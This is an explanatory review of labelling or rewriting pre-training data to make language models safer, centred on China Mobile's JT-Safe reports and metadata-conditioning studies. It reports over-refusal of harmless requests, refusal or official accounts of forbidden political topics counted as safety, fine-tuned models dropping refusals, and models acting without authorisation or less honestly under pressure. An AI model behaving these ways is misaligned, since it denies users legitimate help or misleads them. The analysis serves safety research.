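# Adding world context to pre-training data to make language models safer

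## What training text leaves out, and what "safer" means

Pre-training data for language models comes mostly from web pages, books and code, and it usually omits each text's date, author and purpose. One approach to AI safety is to add world context to this data by restoring some of the missing information, or by rewriting harmful passages so that they explain the harm. Developers who take this approach expect the model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably and make fewer false statements.

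### How a model learns from text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. JT-Safe, a model from the Chinese telecoms operator China Mobile, has a vocabulary of 167,544 tokens (Feng, Meng and colleagues, *JT-Safe*, 2025). At each position in a document, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, training reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. The formula has no term for truth or harm, so it counts false sentences the same way as true ones.

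Pre-training is this exercise at a very large scale. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens after filtering for quality and safety. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer or five more questions, because web pages contain both patterns.

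Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues next-token training on example requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. One of JT-Safe's graders is a separate language model that sorts each answer into one of five classes, from fully safe to severely non-compliant. Most developers do their safety work at this stage, as *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) notes in its survey of the field.

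### One sentence without its surroundings

A training pipeline that keeps only a document's text discards information that readers use to interpret and judge it. *JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026), the report on China Mobile's second model, gives the example "The president announced a new policy yesterday." Someone who reads this sentence in a newspaper knows the country from the masthead and the year from the date line, and so knows which president it refers to. The reader also knows how far to trust the paper, and whether the piece is a news report, an opinion column or an advertisement.

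Suppose the sentence occurs equally often in documents from two presidencies, and the president's name comes next. Without a date, the best possible prediction gives each name a probability of 1/2, for a loss of log₂ 2 = 1 bit per name. With the date in front, the probability of the right name can approach 1 and the loss can approach zero. This is roughly what Feng and colleagues mean when they write that context reduces uncertainty in training. The example somewhat overstates the benefit, since a real article usually mentions the country and some datable event within a paragraph or two. Better next-token prediction also doesn't necessarily make a model safer.

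Developers have three ways to put context back:

- **Label.** They attach facts such as source, date, topic or risk to a document and leave its wording alone, as China Mobile did for JT-Safe.
- **Rewrite.** They replace a harmful document with a version that keeps the facts and explains the harm, as Maini, Goyal and colleagues did in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) for their small model SafeLM.
- **Add new documents.** They write text that the web lacks, for instance articles on why a certain kind of request is harmful, or accounts of how AI systems behave.

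### The case for safety by design

Safety by design means building safety into every stage of making a model, beginning with its data. The argument for it runs like this:

1. Unsafe and false outputs originate in pre-training.
2. Post-training changes behaviour only shallowly, so it cannot be trusted to remove them.
3. Developers should therefore change the pre-training data.

Versions of the idea predate the experiments. Clarke's September 2024 course project, *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, proposed using an existing language model to score every training document for undesirable behaviour, drop the worst and revise the rest. Clarke estimated that this would cost about 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3, but did not train a model to test the proposal.

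Feng and colleagues call it "widely agreed" that unsafe and false outputs originate in pre-training. This is plausible for harmful content, because most of what a model can recite about weapons or fraud comes from its training text. For falsehoods, they cite an analysis from OpenAI. They report that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model will be uncertain about roughly 20% of birthdays. This mechanism is real, but it is awkward for their remedy, because the model lacks a second mention of the birthday, and a source label on the only page that gives it does not supply one. They concede in the same passage that post-training also adds errors, by encouraging models to answer confidently beyond what they have learned.

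### How shallow is post-training?

The main evidence comes from benign fine-tuning, which means training a finished assistant further on harmless data. An early report, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on two ordinary collections of instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. Safety degraded, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo it degraded more for some kinds of harm than for others.

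The largest recent test is by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models and asked each one for help with harmful tasks. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses a request for instructions on robbing a bank. After 200 training steps on 1,600 Alpaca examples, none of them about robbery, it begins its answer with a plan for the robbery.

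The effect depended on the training data. With LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 fine-tunes of the seven main models. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, mostly did no harm; the exception was OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K caused substantial damage in two models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which kept its refusals in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. Differences in training recipe probably explain the disagreement. It matters because Maini and colleagues also used GSM8K to show that ordinary safety training is brittle. In their standard 1.7-billion-parameter model, the success rate of harmful requests nearly quadrupled after training on GSM8K, but a result from a model that small may not carry over to larger ones.

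*Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a survey, gives several explanations for why training on harmless data can undo a model's refusals. One is that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to open with an apology, and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. Further training that teaches the model to open every answer helpfully can undo this. Another explanation is a theoretical result that fine-tuned models drift back towards the patterns of pre-training, which used far more data.

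Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But a few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals.

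This result both supports and weakens the case for safety by design. It confirms that refusals are shallow and easily disturbed. But it also suggests that the model still detects harm and only stops acting on it, in which case documents that explain harm would teach it something it has already learned. However, a probe shows what a model's activations contain, which may differ from what the model uses. Changing the data could still help by tying recognition of harm more firmly to refusal, but so could a better fine-tuning method, such as the one in *RefusalGuard*, which preserved refusals much better. The direct evidence for changing the data comes from SafeLM. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found that SafeLM largely kept its refusals through GSM8K training that sharply weakened those of a standard model. It also found that SafeLM's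 general ability was substantially lower.

### What post-training still does

Defenders of post-training can answer that it produces most of the refusals that anyone measures today, and China Mobile's own figures support this. In the first JT-Safe report, the plain base model averaged 82.97 on four safety benchmarks. Adding context to its data, with no post-training, raised the average to 85.54. Post-training without the added context raised it to 95.62, and the two together raised it to 97.32. Post-training alone therefore added almost 13 points, and context alone added between two and three. A defender of adding context could fairly reply that, if the context caused the final 1.7-point gain, it closed about two fifths of the gap to 100 that remained after post-training.

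The leading American laboratories work on safety at several levels at once. OpenAI describes layers of protection that start with "post-trained model refusals", followed by classifiers that screen traffic and then detection of misuse after the fact. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra credits the model's gains in alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and does not separate their effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much safety can improve without further training. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests through the programming interface with no standing instructions, and to 99.53% on the company's website, where Anthropic puts written instructions before every conversation.

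These figures describe models as released, while the criticism of shallowness is about what remains after someone modifies them, so both can be right. A company that keeps its weights private can control who fine-tunes the model and can test the result. Once the weights are public, as with JT-Safe-V2-35B, anyone can modify the model as Cao and colleagues did.

### Six things that "safer" can mean

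"Safer" often means quite different things in different papers in this field. The table lists six meanings, each with a result from one of the reports above. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals.

| "Safer" as | What testers count | A reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Plainly harmful requests that get no help | Claude Fable 5.1: 94.67% without standing instructions (Anthropic) |
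| Resisting attacks | The same, when the request comes as a jailbreak | GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, its predecessor 59% (OpenAI) |
| Not producing toxic text | Answers free of abusive or offensive language | JT-Safe-V2 scores 95.85 on the benchmark Sweeval, Qwen3-32B 64.26 (Feng and colleagues) |
| Not stating falsehoods | True answers to factual questions | JT-Safe-V2 scores 81.57 on TruthfulQA, Qwen3-235B 81.88 (Feng and colleagues) |
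| Not acting against users | Unauthorised or destructive actions during a task | GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many serious flags as its predecessor over 54,000 simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) |
| Conforming to a state's content rules | Answers in line with official values | JT-Safe-V2 scores 99.66 on CNsafe, its four rivals 95.43 to 99.61 (Feng and colleagues) |

The JT-Safe reports count conformity to a state's rules as part of safety, which makes it easy to overlook. The first report lists "Politically Sensitive" as one of six domains in its safety training data, beside pornography and misinformation, and adds special requirements for sectors that include "Party Building and Government Affairs". The second has a benchmark category called "core values". A model does well by this standard if it declines to discuss a forbidden political event or gives a false official account of it. By most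 other standards of safety, the first response is a refusal of a harmless question and the second is also a falsehood. An average score over such benchmarks can rise without the model becoming any harder to misuse.

Even with no politics involved, a single model can be safer in one sense and less safe in another. Anthropic found the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 its most robust yet on an outside test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. But it was somewhat worse than its recent predecessors at handling plainly harmful requests, and less honest under pressure.

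### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, so a lower rate means a safer model. Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request because it looks harmful, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

Suppose a tester sends a model 200 harmful requests and it complies with 23, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 11.5%. The tester also sends 200 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and the model refuses 42, for an over-refusal rate of 21%. After more safety training, the model complies with only 5 of the harmful requests, so its ASR falls to 2.5%, but it refuses 158 of the harmless ones, or 79%. Judged by ASR alone, the model looks more than four times safer, but a model could get a perfect ASR of zero by refusing every request.

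The invented figures are close to real ones. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model only on adversarial requests cut its attack success rate on one benchmark from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%. Refusals of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%. A control run raised them by only 8 to 10 points, so the adversarial data caused most of the increase. Anthropic's standing instructions raised over-refusal far less, from 0% to 0.34% on its own set of sensitive but harmless questions, while increasing the rate of harmless responses by almost five points.

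An ASR also depends on what the tester counts as compliance. Anthropic grades strictly, and marked down some answers that refused the explicit request but then gave practical details about reducing the harm. Base models do not follow requests, so Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as the openings of texts and counted how often a base model continued with the harmful content. Their standard base model did so 44% of the time. This figure is not comparable to an assistant's ASR, even for the same list of harms, because continuing a text and responding to a request are different tasks.

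## Choosing which facts about a document to record

China Mobile calls its enriched training documents Data with World Context (DWC). It trained the first JT-Safe model on 1.5 trillion tokens of DWC in the second of three pre-training stages, after 4.5 trillion tokens of general text. To produce DWC, the company had to decide which documents to discard, which facts to record about the rest, and what new text to add.

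### Cleaning and filtering

The pipeline first converts files into one format, extracts any fields that came with them and identifies the language. It then removes emoji, stray spaces and garbled characters, and converts between simplified and traditional Chinese. Further rules and models delete unwanted documents, paragraphs or sentences. Another step removes duplicates, which it finds by comparing web addresses, wording and meaning.

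Three models then classify each document. One identifies the most suitable audience from the subject and reading level, and another rates the writing quality as high, medium or low. The third is a safety filter, which Feng and colleagues describe as "filtering out information related to pornography, politics, illegality, advertising, etc." The pipeline also limits statistics such as the share of sensitive words and perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text.

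Feng and colleagues give no thresholds and no count of what the filters removed. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on another Chinese model, is more specific, giving about 13 million blocked domains and 36,289 blocked words. Without such numbers, JT-Safe's safety labels are hard to interpret, because only documents that pass the filter can carry one. The labels apply mostly to borderline text if China Mobile's filter is strict, but if it is lenient, the model reads a lot of harmful text with a warning attached.

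### Six groups of labels

Suppose the following invented news item passes the filters. It appeared in a local newspaper on Friday 14 November 2025.

> A valve failed at the Port Ellery water works on Tuesday and released chlorine gas. The operator shut the plant and told residents to stay indoors. The plant reopened on Thursday after engineers replaced the valve. A union official said the company had ignored a warning about the valve in March.

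The table shows its labels under the first JT-Safe scheme. Feng and colleagues printed no sample record, so the labels are invented, but the six groups and the intended lessons are theirs.

| Group | Labels for the news item | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and author | 14 November 2025; Port Ellery, Canada; A. Moreau, staff reporter | To tell current information from outdated, and to weigh a statement by its author's affiliation |
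| Subject category | Industry / Water supply | To draw on knowledge from the right field |
| Source and its authority | *Port Ellery Courier*; local newspaper; medium authority | How much confidence a claim deserves, and what tone suits the source |
| Dialogue type | None (the item is not a dialogue) | To follow the conventions of, say, a casual chat or a customer service call |
| Audience, sentiment and difficulty | General adult; negative; no step-by-step reasoning needed | To suit an answer to its reader, and to reason in steps when a problem is hard |
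| Safety risk | Low | To associate certain content and sources with bias, misinformation or toxicity |

The date is the most useful fact here because it shows that "Tuesday" means 11 November 2025 and "March" means March 2025, which a reader couldn't work out from the text alone. The publisher's name is also new information. A capable model could infer the subject, sentiment and difficulty from the text, so those labels only provide the same information sooner. The sentiment label is also unclear in this case. It should record the author's attitude, but the reporter is neutral and the complaint comes from the union official.

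Feng and colleagues claim that labeling a document with a subject category activates the model's relevant knowledge in advance, and that developers can trace a model's mistake to the labels that activated the parameters responsible. They report no experiments that test for either effect inside the model.

Their claims about source labels are easier to assess. They expect the model to write more formally when imitating a government website than when imitating a personal blog. This is likely, since a model that predicts government pages has to match their style. They also expect it to treat a preprint (a paper that no journal has yet reviewed) with more caution than an article in a good journal. This is harder to learn from labels, because preprints are usually written with as much confidence as journal articles, so learning to predict them does little to teach caution. The model would have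 to learn from many documents that later work contradicts preprints more often than it contradicts journal articles.

### What version 2 changed

For JT-Safe-V2, Feng and colleagues sorted the annotations into three layers. The factual layer holds most of the older labels, such as date, place, domain and source, and adds the people, organisations and other entities mentioned in the text. The logical layer records how statements connect through causes, sequences in time, conditions and chains of reasoning. The cognitive layer records the document's audience, why someone would read it, what they could learn from it and what values it expresses.

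For documents dense with knowledge, version 2 also breaks long texts into "knowledge points", each a single concept or statement. It stores everything as JSON, a common format for data with named fields. A `text` field holds the original document and a `meta` field holds the annotations. The record for the Port Ellery item might look like this, with every field name except those two invented:

```json
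{
  "text": "A valve failed at the Port Ellery water works on Tuesday ...",
  "meta": {
    "factual": {
      "published": "2025-11-14",
      "place": "Port Ellery, Canada",
      "source": "Port Ellery Courier, local newspaper",
      "domain": "Industry/Water supply",
      "entities": ["Port Ellery water works", "chlorine"],
      "safety": "low risk"
    },
    "logical": {
      "cause": "valve failure -> chlorine release -> plant closure",
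      "sequence": ["March: warning", "11 Nov: leak", "13 Nov: reopening"]
    },
    "cognitive": {
      "purpose": "find out what happened and whether the danger is over",
      "learning_objective": "how one failed part can close a plant",
      "values": "public safety, employer accountability",
      "audience": "general adult"
    },
    "knowledge_points": [
      "A valve failure released chlorine on 11 November 2025.",
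      "The plant reopened on 13 November with a new valve.",
      "A union official said the company had ignored a warning in March."
    ]
  }
}
```

This item is too short to need splitting, but it shows how splitting can introduce an error. The last knowledge point keeps the words "a union official said". If the annotating model shortened it to "The company ignored a warning in March", a training set meant to make a language model more truthful would present an allegation as fact.

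Version 2 also relies more on interpretation. Anyone can check a publication date against the page, but the values field is a matter of opinion. One annotator might write "employer accountability", another "labour dispute", and a third might see a threat to public confidence in the water supply.

Another difficulty is that the logical layer and the knowledge points mostly restate the text. Version 2 places metadata before the document during training, but Feng and colleagues don't specify whether that metadata includes the knowledge points. If it does, the model can predict much of the document by copying. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of this: their models predicted a page's text better when given its web address. They attribute this to copying, since an address often contains words from the page. They found no clear relation between how well the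 models predicted the training text and their benchmark scores.

### Making the industry data

The pipeline also adds text about industry. Feng and colleagues argue that news, social media and advertising crowd out industrial material on the web, and that models hallucinate in fields where they have too little training data. They divide industry into 29 primary categories and more than 200 secondary ones, including energy, agriculture, aviation and finance. They take this text from papers and books, web pages, exam questions, knowledge graphs (databases of linked concepts) and partners, including other parts of China Mobile.

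They turn it into training data as follows:

1. **Topic tree.** They draw up a tree of the whole field from the top down, from domains to specific situations to core concepts, and then fill the end points with data. For the water works, one branch might run from water supply to disinfection to chlorine dosing to valve maintenance.
2. **Extraction.** Models specialised in each field take the main content, key concepts and expert opinions out of papers, industry reports and patents. Under valve maintenance, this might yield a recommended interval between inspections.
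3. **Role-based dialogues.** They write profiles of typical workers, such as an R&D engineer or a policy analyst, and give each one tasks and conversations that use the extracted knowledge. A maintenance engineer might ask a supplier how to test an ageing valve.

The tree has a practical advantage over a collection of web pages because its empty end points show where data is missing. The dialogues are riskier because they are new text. If the extraction step gets the inspection interval wrong, an expert character will confidently repeat the error. Feng and colleagues don't report an error rate for the dialogues or how many tokens of industry data the model read. The industry data is also separate from the labels, so it could improve a model's answers about industry even if the labels had no effect.

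### Coarse or fine labels

A developer can record a document's quality on a scale of three levels or thirty. In an early comparison, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses made pre-training faster, while coarse quality scores and broad labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference.

Fan and colleagues then tried finer versions of the same labels on models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on educational web pages. Quality scores with three levels again had no effect. When they kept an extra digit of the same scores, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without labels. Labels from a fixed set of 576 topic and format combinations also had no effect, but with free-form descriptions of topic and format written by a language model, the model needed only 80 billion tokens.

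The gains at the end of training were small. The unlabelled model averaged 46.7 on nine benchmarks, while the models with fine-grained quality or topic labels averaged 47.3 and the one with full web addresses averaged 47.7. A model that received both the address and the fine-grained quality score learned faster at first, but finished about level with a model with no labels.

This evidence suggests that JT-Safe's most useful labels are specific ones, such as the website, and its least useful are broad ones, such as "Industry". A record with dozens of fields might be no better than one with a few. However, these experiments measured general ability, not safety, and JT-Safe is more than 20 times larger than the models used.

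*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with China Mobile's account of why labels work. Models did just as well when the researchers replaced web addresses with hashes, meaningless codes that still marked which documents belonged together. For general ability, then, grouping documents by origin seems to be enough, even when the labels are meaningless. Readable labels may still be better for truthfulness, because a model could apply what it has learned about "peer-reviewed journal" to a journal it has never seen, which it could not do with a code.

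### What labelling costs

Developers use language models to label documents because there are billions of them, too many to label by hand. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write 18 labels for each document, also in JSON. The labels, which include subject, audience, depth of reasoning, region and safety, overlap considerably with JT-Safe's. They don't include the date, author or publisher. A model can seldom work these out from the text alone, so developers have to take them from the web page or from the records of the crawler that downloaded it.

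The propella-1 model takes about 10.3 hours to process a million documents on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Smaller models need even less computing. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a collection of 23.6 billion web documents, which a model with half a billion parameters labelled in 12 fields. The labelling took about 90,000 hours of computing on AMD's MI300X chips, or just under four hours per million documents.

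Feng and colleagues don't report how much compute their labelling took, but it can be roughly estimated. Documents in Essential-Web average about 1,000 tokens. At that length, JT-Safe's 1.5 trillion DWC tokens would be 1.5 billion documents, which the propella-1 model could label in about 15,000 H100 hours. Training a model with 35.4 billion parameters on the same tokens takes about 6 × (35.4 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations, or some 220,000 hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Labelling would therefore add around 7% to the chip hours for that training stage. Version 2 probably takes more compute, because the propella-1 model writes only about 145 tokens per document, and a list of causes and knowledge points for a long article would be much longer.

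Defining the labels also takes work. Idahl and colleagues spent about two weeks refining their 8,000-word instructions for annotators, which include rules for borderline cases of each label. They published the instructions with the model. Feng and colleagues published no such instructions for either version, and they don't name the models they used to produce their labels.

### When labels are wrong

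Neither JT-Safe report gives an accuracy figure for any label, and even a modest error rate can make a label much less useful. In the earlier example of the president's new policy, a correct date was worth 1 bit. Suppose the date points to the wrong presidency one time in ten, perhaps because the pipeline recorded when it downloaded a page and not when the page first appeared. The lowest loss the model can reach is then −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, so the errors remove nearly half of the date's value.

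Another problem with safety labels is that unsafe documents are rare. If 1,000 out of 100,000 documents are unsafe, a classifier that catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless ones would flag 900 unsafe documents and 4,950 harmless ones. About 85% of its warnings would be false. Many of the false warnings would probably be on medical pages, histories of war and news items about chlorine. A model trained on these labels could learn to treat such subjects as dangerous, and might then refuse harmless questions about them.

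Published scores for other labelling systems are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. Idahl and colleagues tested their 4-billion-parameter model on 3,000 documents and report a score of 0.779, where 1 is perfect. The score measures agreement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, not with people. They acknowledge that the two models may make the same errors, and that they have not yet tested whether filtering by their labels improves a trained model. The commercial models that labelled their training set were least dependable on problematic documents, where safety labels are most useful. These models sometimes refused to process such documents, so the researchers had to label a small number by hand.

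### Who decides what is credible or unsafe

In the Port Ellery example, someone had to decide that the *Courier* has medium authority. Feng and colleagues include the authority of websites and journals among their labels, but they don't explain who assigns it or publish a list of credible sources. Their example of a source that signals risk is "a political criticism website", which they say may be biased about certain events. They also mention known propaganda outlets. They mention government websites in the same passage only as examples of formal writing, although a government site can be as biased as its critics.

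These ratings also affect later training. One of the graders in JT-Safe's reinforcement learning traces an answer to the training documents that support it and checks whether they come from reliable sources. For version 2, Feng and colleagues compare answers with evidence from the training data and from "trusted websites". This training pushes the model towards whatever the approved sources report, and it gives a correct statement a lower reward if the statement appears only on a distrusted site.

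The reports are equally vague about what is unsafe. Feng and colleagues don't define the "politics" that their filter removes or the "Politically Sensitive" domain in their safety training data. The best available guide is a pair of Chinese national standards that China Mobile's parent group helped to draft. Both took effect on 1 November 2025, a few weeks after the first JT-Safe report.

One of them, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), lists 31 risks in training data and model output. Many would be familiar anywhere, such as terrorism, discrimination and violations of privacy. But the first group, on "socialist core values", also includes inciting people to subvert state power and "harming the national image". The standard turns the list into numbers:

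- A developer must sample every source and reject it if more than 5% of its content contains "illegal and unhealthy information", which covers 29 of the 31 risks.
- The developer's list of filter keywords must have at least 10,000 entries, with 200 or more for each risk in the core values group.
- After filtering, at least 96% of a manual sample of 4,000 items must be free of these risks, and at least 98% of a larger automated sample.

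The 5% rule applies to whole sources. If assessors decide that 6% of a newspaper's articles harm the national image, the developer cannot use the other 94% either, including the weather reports and the news about burst valves. The standard still expects models to discuss politics, since it also requires a set of at least 500 questions that a model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history.

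Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated an early draft of the companion standard on data as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024). The center notes in its introduction that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Under the final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), developers who add metadata to a web document must include its address. For material from an outside dataset, they must name the dataset and the organisation behind it. The standard leaves other labels to the developer and has no rule for rating a source's authority. JT-Safe's source labels therefore overlap with a record that Chinese developers already have to keep, while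 the credibility ratings are China Mobile's own addition.

Every labelling scheme depends on someone's judgement, and Idahl and colleagues say theirs reflects one team's choices. They published their definitions, so outsiders can at least look up what counts as unsafe and dispute it. A developer could also leave out the ratings and record only facts that others can check, such as the publisher and the date. The experiment with hashed addresses suggests that omitting the ratings would do little harm to the model's general ability. The model would then form its own associations with each source from the training text. But next-token training teaches the model to predict that text, and a false claim that many sites repeat can be easier to predict than a correction that appears on one.

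## Putting the labels into training

The usual way to train a model on labels is metadata conditioning, in which the developer writes the labels as ordinary tokens in front of each text and trains the model to predict the text that follows. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) used this method to train a model with 1.63 billion parameters. Each training sequence began with a code for the text's origin, such as Wikipedia, product reviews or one of 45 Reddit forums. Given the words "A knife" after the code for horror, the trained model wrote about a scream and a spider. After the code for reviews, it wrote "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well" and added a rating of 4.0.

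Keskar and colleagues wanted control over style, and their model always expected a code. Most later researchers wanted the labels to help the model learn, and the trained model to work for users who supply no label.

### The procedure

For the Port Ellery news item, a developer would go through four steps:

1. **Prepend the metadata.** The developer writes "Port Ellery Courier, 14 November 2025" in front of the article. If a document is too long for one training sequence, each piece gets its own copy.
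2. **Mark the boundaries.** One new token opens the metadata and another closes it, so that the model can distinguish a label from an article that happens to begin with a newspaper's name and a date.
3. **Mask the loss.** The model reads the metadata, but training ignores how well the model would have predicted it.
4. **Cool down.** For the last stretch of training, the developer switches to plain text.

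Feng and colleagues describe prepending, boundary tokens and masking for JT-Safe-V2, but they describe no cooldown. The first JT-Safe did have a short final training stage, but they used it to let the model handle longer texts and kept the earlier mix of data types.

Write m for the metadata and x₁ … xₙ for the tokens of the article. Training then minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, m)

where t runs from 1 to n. The only change from ordinary pre-training is the m at the end.

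The model can still learn to use a masked label, because every prediction of the article's words depends on m, and training reinforces any use of the label that improves those predictions. Without masking, the model would also be trained to predict the newspaper and date with no preceding text. In preliminary experiments for *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues at Princeton found that training without masking slightly lowered benchmark scores. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes counting the labels in the loss at first and masking them later, on the hypothesis that the model had by then learned to use them.

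### Why labels lower the loss

No model can get its average loss below the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a reader who knows all the probabilities. The entropy of a single token is −Σ p log₂ p bits, summed over the possible tokens. H(X) is the entropy of the text X, and H(X|M) is the average entropy that remains for a reader who knows the metadata M.

A reader can learn the text and its label in either order, and the total uncertainty is the same both ways:

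H(M) + H(X|M) = H(X) + H(M|X)

Moving H(M) to the right-hand side gives

H(X|M) = H(X) − [H(M) − H(M|X)] = H(X) − I(X;M)

The term in brackets is the mutual information, I(X;M), the amount of information the text gives about its label, which equals the amount the label gives about the text. It is never negative, so a label either lowers the floor or leaves it unchanged. Without masking, training would count the label as well as the text, and the floor for the two together would be H(M) + H(X|M), which is never less than H(X).

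Suppose two sources are equally common, and at a certain point in a sentence, one uses a particular word with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Without a label, the best estimate of the word's probability is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, for an average loss of 1 bit. With a label, the average loss is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits. The label therefore reduces the average loss by about 0.53 bits.

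This benefit shrinks as a document goes on, because the earlier text helps identify the source. Suppose the same choice of word comes up repeatedly, and each source chooses independently each time. A reader who has seen one earlier choice can guess the source correctly nine times out of ten, which lowers the loss without a label to 0.68 bits. After two earlier choices, the loss without a label averages 0.59 bits, 0.12 more than with one.

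Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write the remaining benefit as I(Y;F|C), the information that a label F adds about the upcoming text Y once the context C is known. They wanted a model that relies heavily on its labels, so they spliced together segments of different documents, which makes the earlier text less useful for predicting what comes next.

### JT-Safe's loss curves

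Feng and colleagues ran the second stage of JT-Safe's pre-training both with DWC and with the same data without its added context. They left the other knowledge-rich data unchanged. They report that the training loss was "significantly lower" with DWC and present this as an intuitive way to see what DWC does for the model.

The example of the two sources shows why this is weak evidence of a better model. A model that has learned exactly how often each source uses the word has a loss of 0.47 bits with the label and 1 bit without it, even though its weights are the same in both cases. The difference measures the information in the label, and any informative label would lower the loss. A developer could lower the curve further by putting a summary in front of each document, but the model might then learn less from the text.

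The loss curves for the first JT-Safe are also hard to interpret, because Feng and colleagues describe masking the metadata tokens only for version 2. If the first version's loss included those tokens, predictable fields such as the document type would have lowered the average loss by themselves.

A fairer comparison would score both models on the same plain text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) did this with artificial data. Its label-trained models had a much lower loss when the test text came with labels, but without labels they did no better than a model that had never seen any. If the same is true of DWC, we would expect curves like JT-Safe's. Feng and colleagues also report higher benchmark scores with DWC. These scores are more relevant evidence, but they have problems too.

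### The MeCo experiments

Gao and colleagues ran the main test of the full procedure, which they call MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". They labeled the training text with the domain name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training and left the labels out for the last 10%. They then tested the models, without using labels, on ten benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge and common sense.

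| Model size | Training tokens | Average score, plain text | Average score, MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on plain text needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same 56.7, so MeCo used 33% less data. The addresses take almost no effort to collect, because web crawls already record them. MeCo also raised the average for models trained on two lower-quality collections of web text, from 50.5 to 51.6 on one and from 53.2 to 54.0 on the other.

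The gains are consistent but small, and Gao and colleagues had the budget for only one run per model. They estimate that chance moves the average by about 0.1 points, but they measured this by repeating only the last tenth of one training run, so the true variation between runs is probably larger.

The gain at 1.6 billion parameters was also uneven. Scores rose by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and by 3.3 on TruthfulQA, but fell on three other benchmarks. OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA account for 8.5 points of the total gain of 10 across the ten benchmarks. OpenBookQA scores improved at every model size, but on TruthfulQA the MeCo model with 3 billion parameters scored 36.4, below the plain model's 38.1.

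These experiments give another reason not to judge a model by its loss. The MeCo model scored higher on the benchmarks than the plain model, but its perplexity on held-out text was slightly worse, at 13.3 compared with 13.2. The plain model trained on 240 billion tokens had a better perplexity of 12.9, but its benchmark average was the same as MeCo's.

When Gao and colleagues kept the labels on throughout training, without a cooldown, the average score fell to 50.3, more than five points below the plain model. Most of the drop came from two benchmarks. CommonsenseQA fell from 64.8 to 37.2, and the harder of two sets of science questions fell from 42.7 to 28.8. In training, every document had started with an address, but the test questions had none. Mixing in 10% plain text from the start raised the average to 56.4, nearly as high as when the plain text was saved for the end. A cooldown of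 20% worked about as well as 10%, but 30% was worse.

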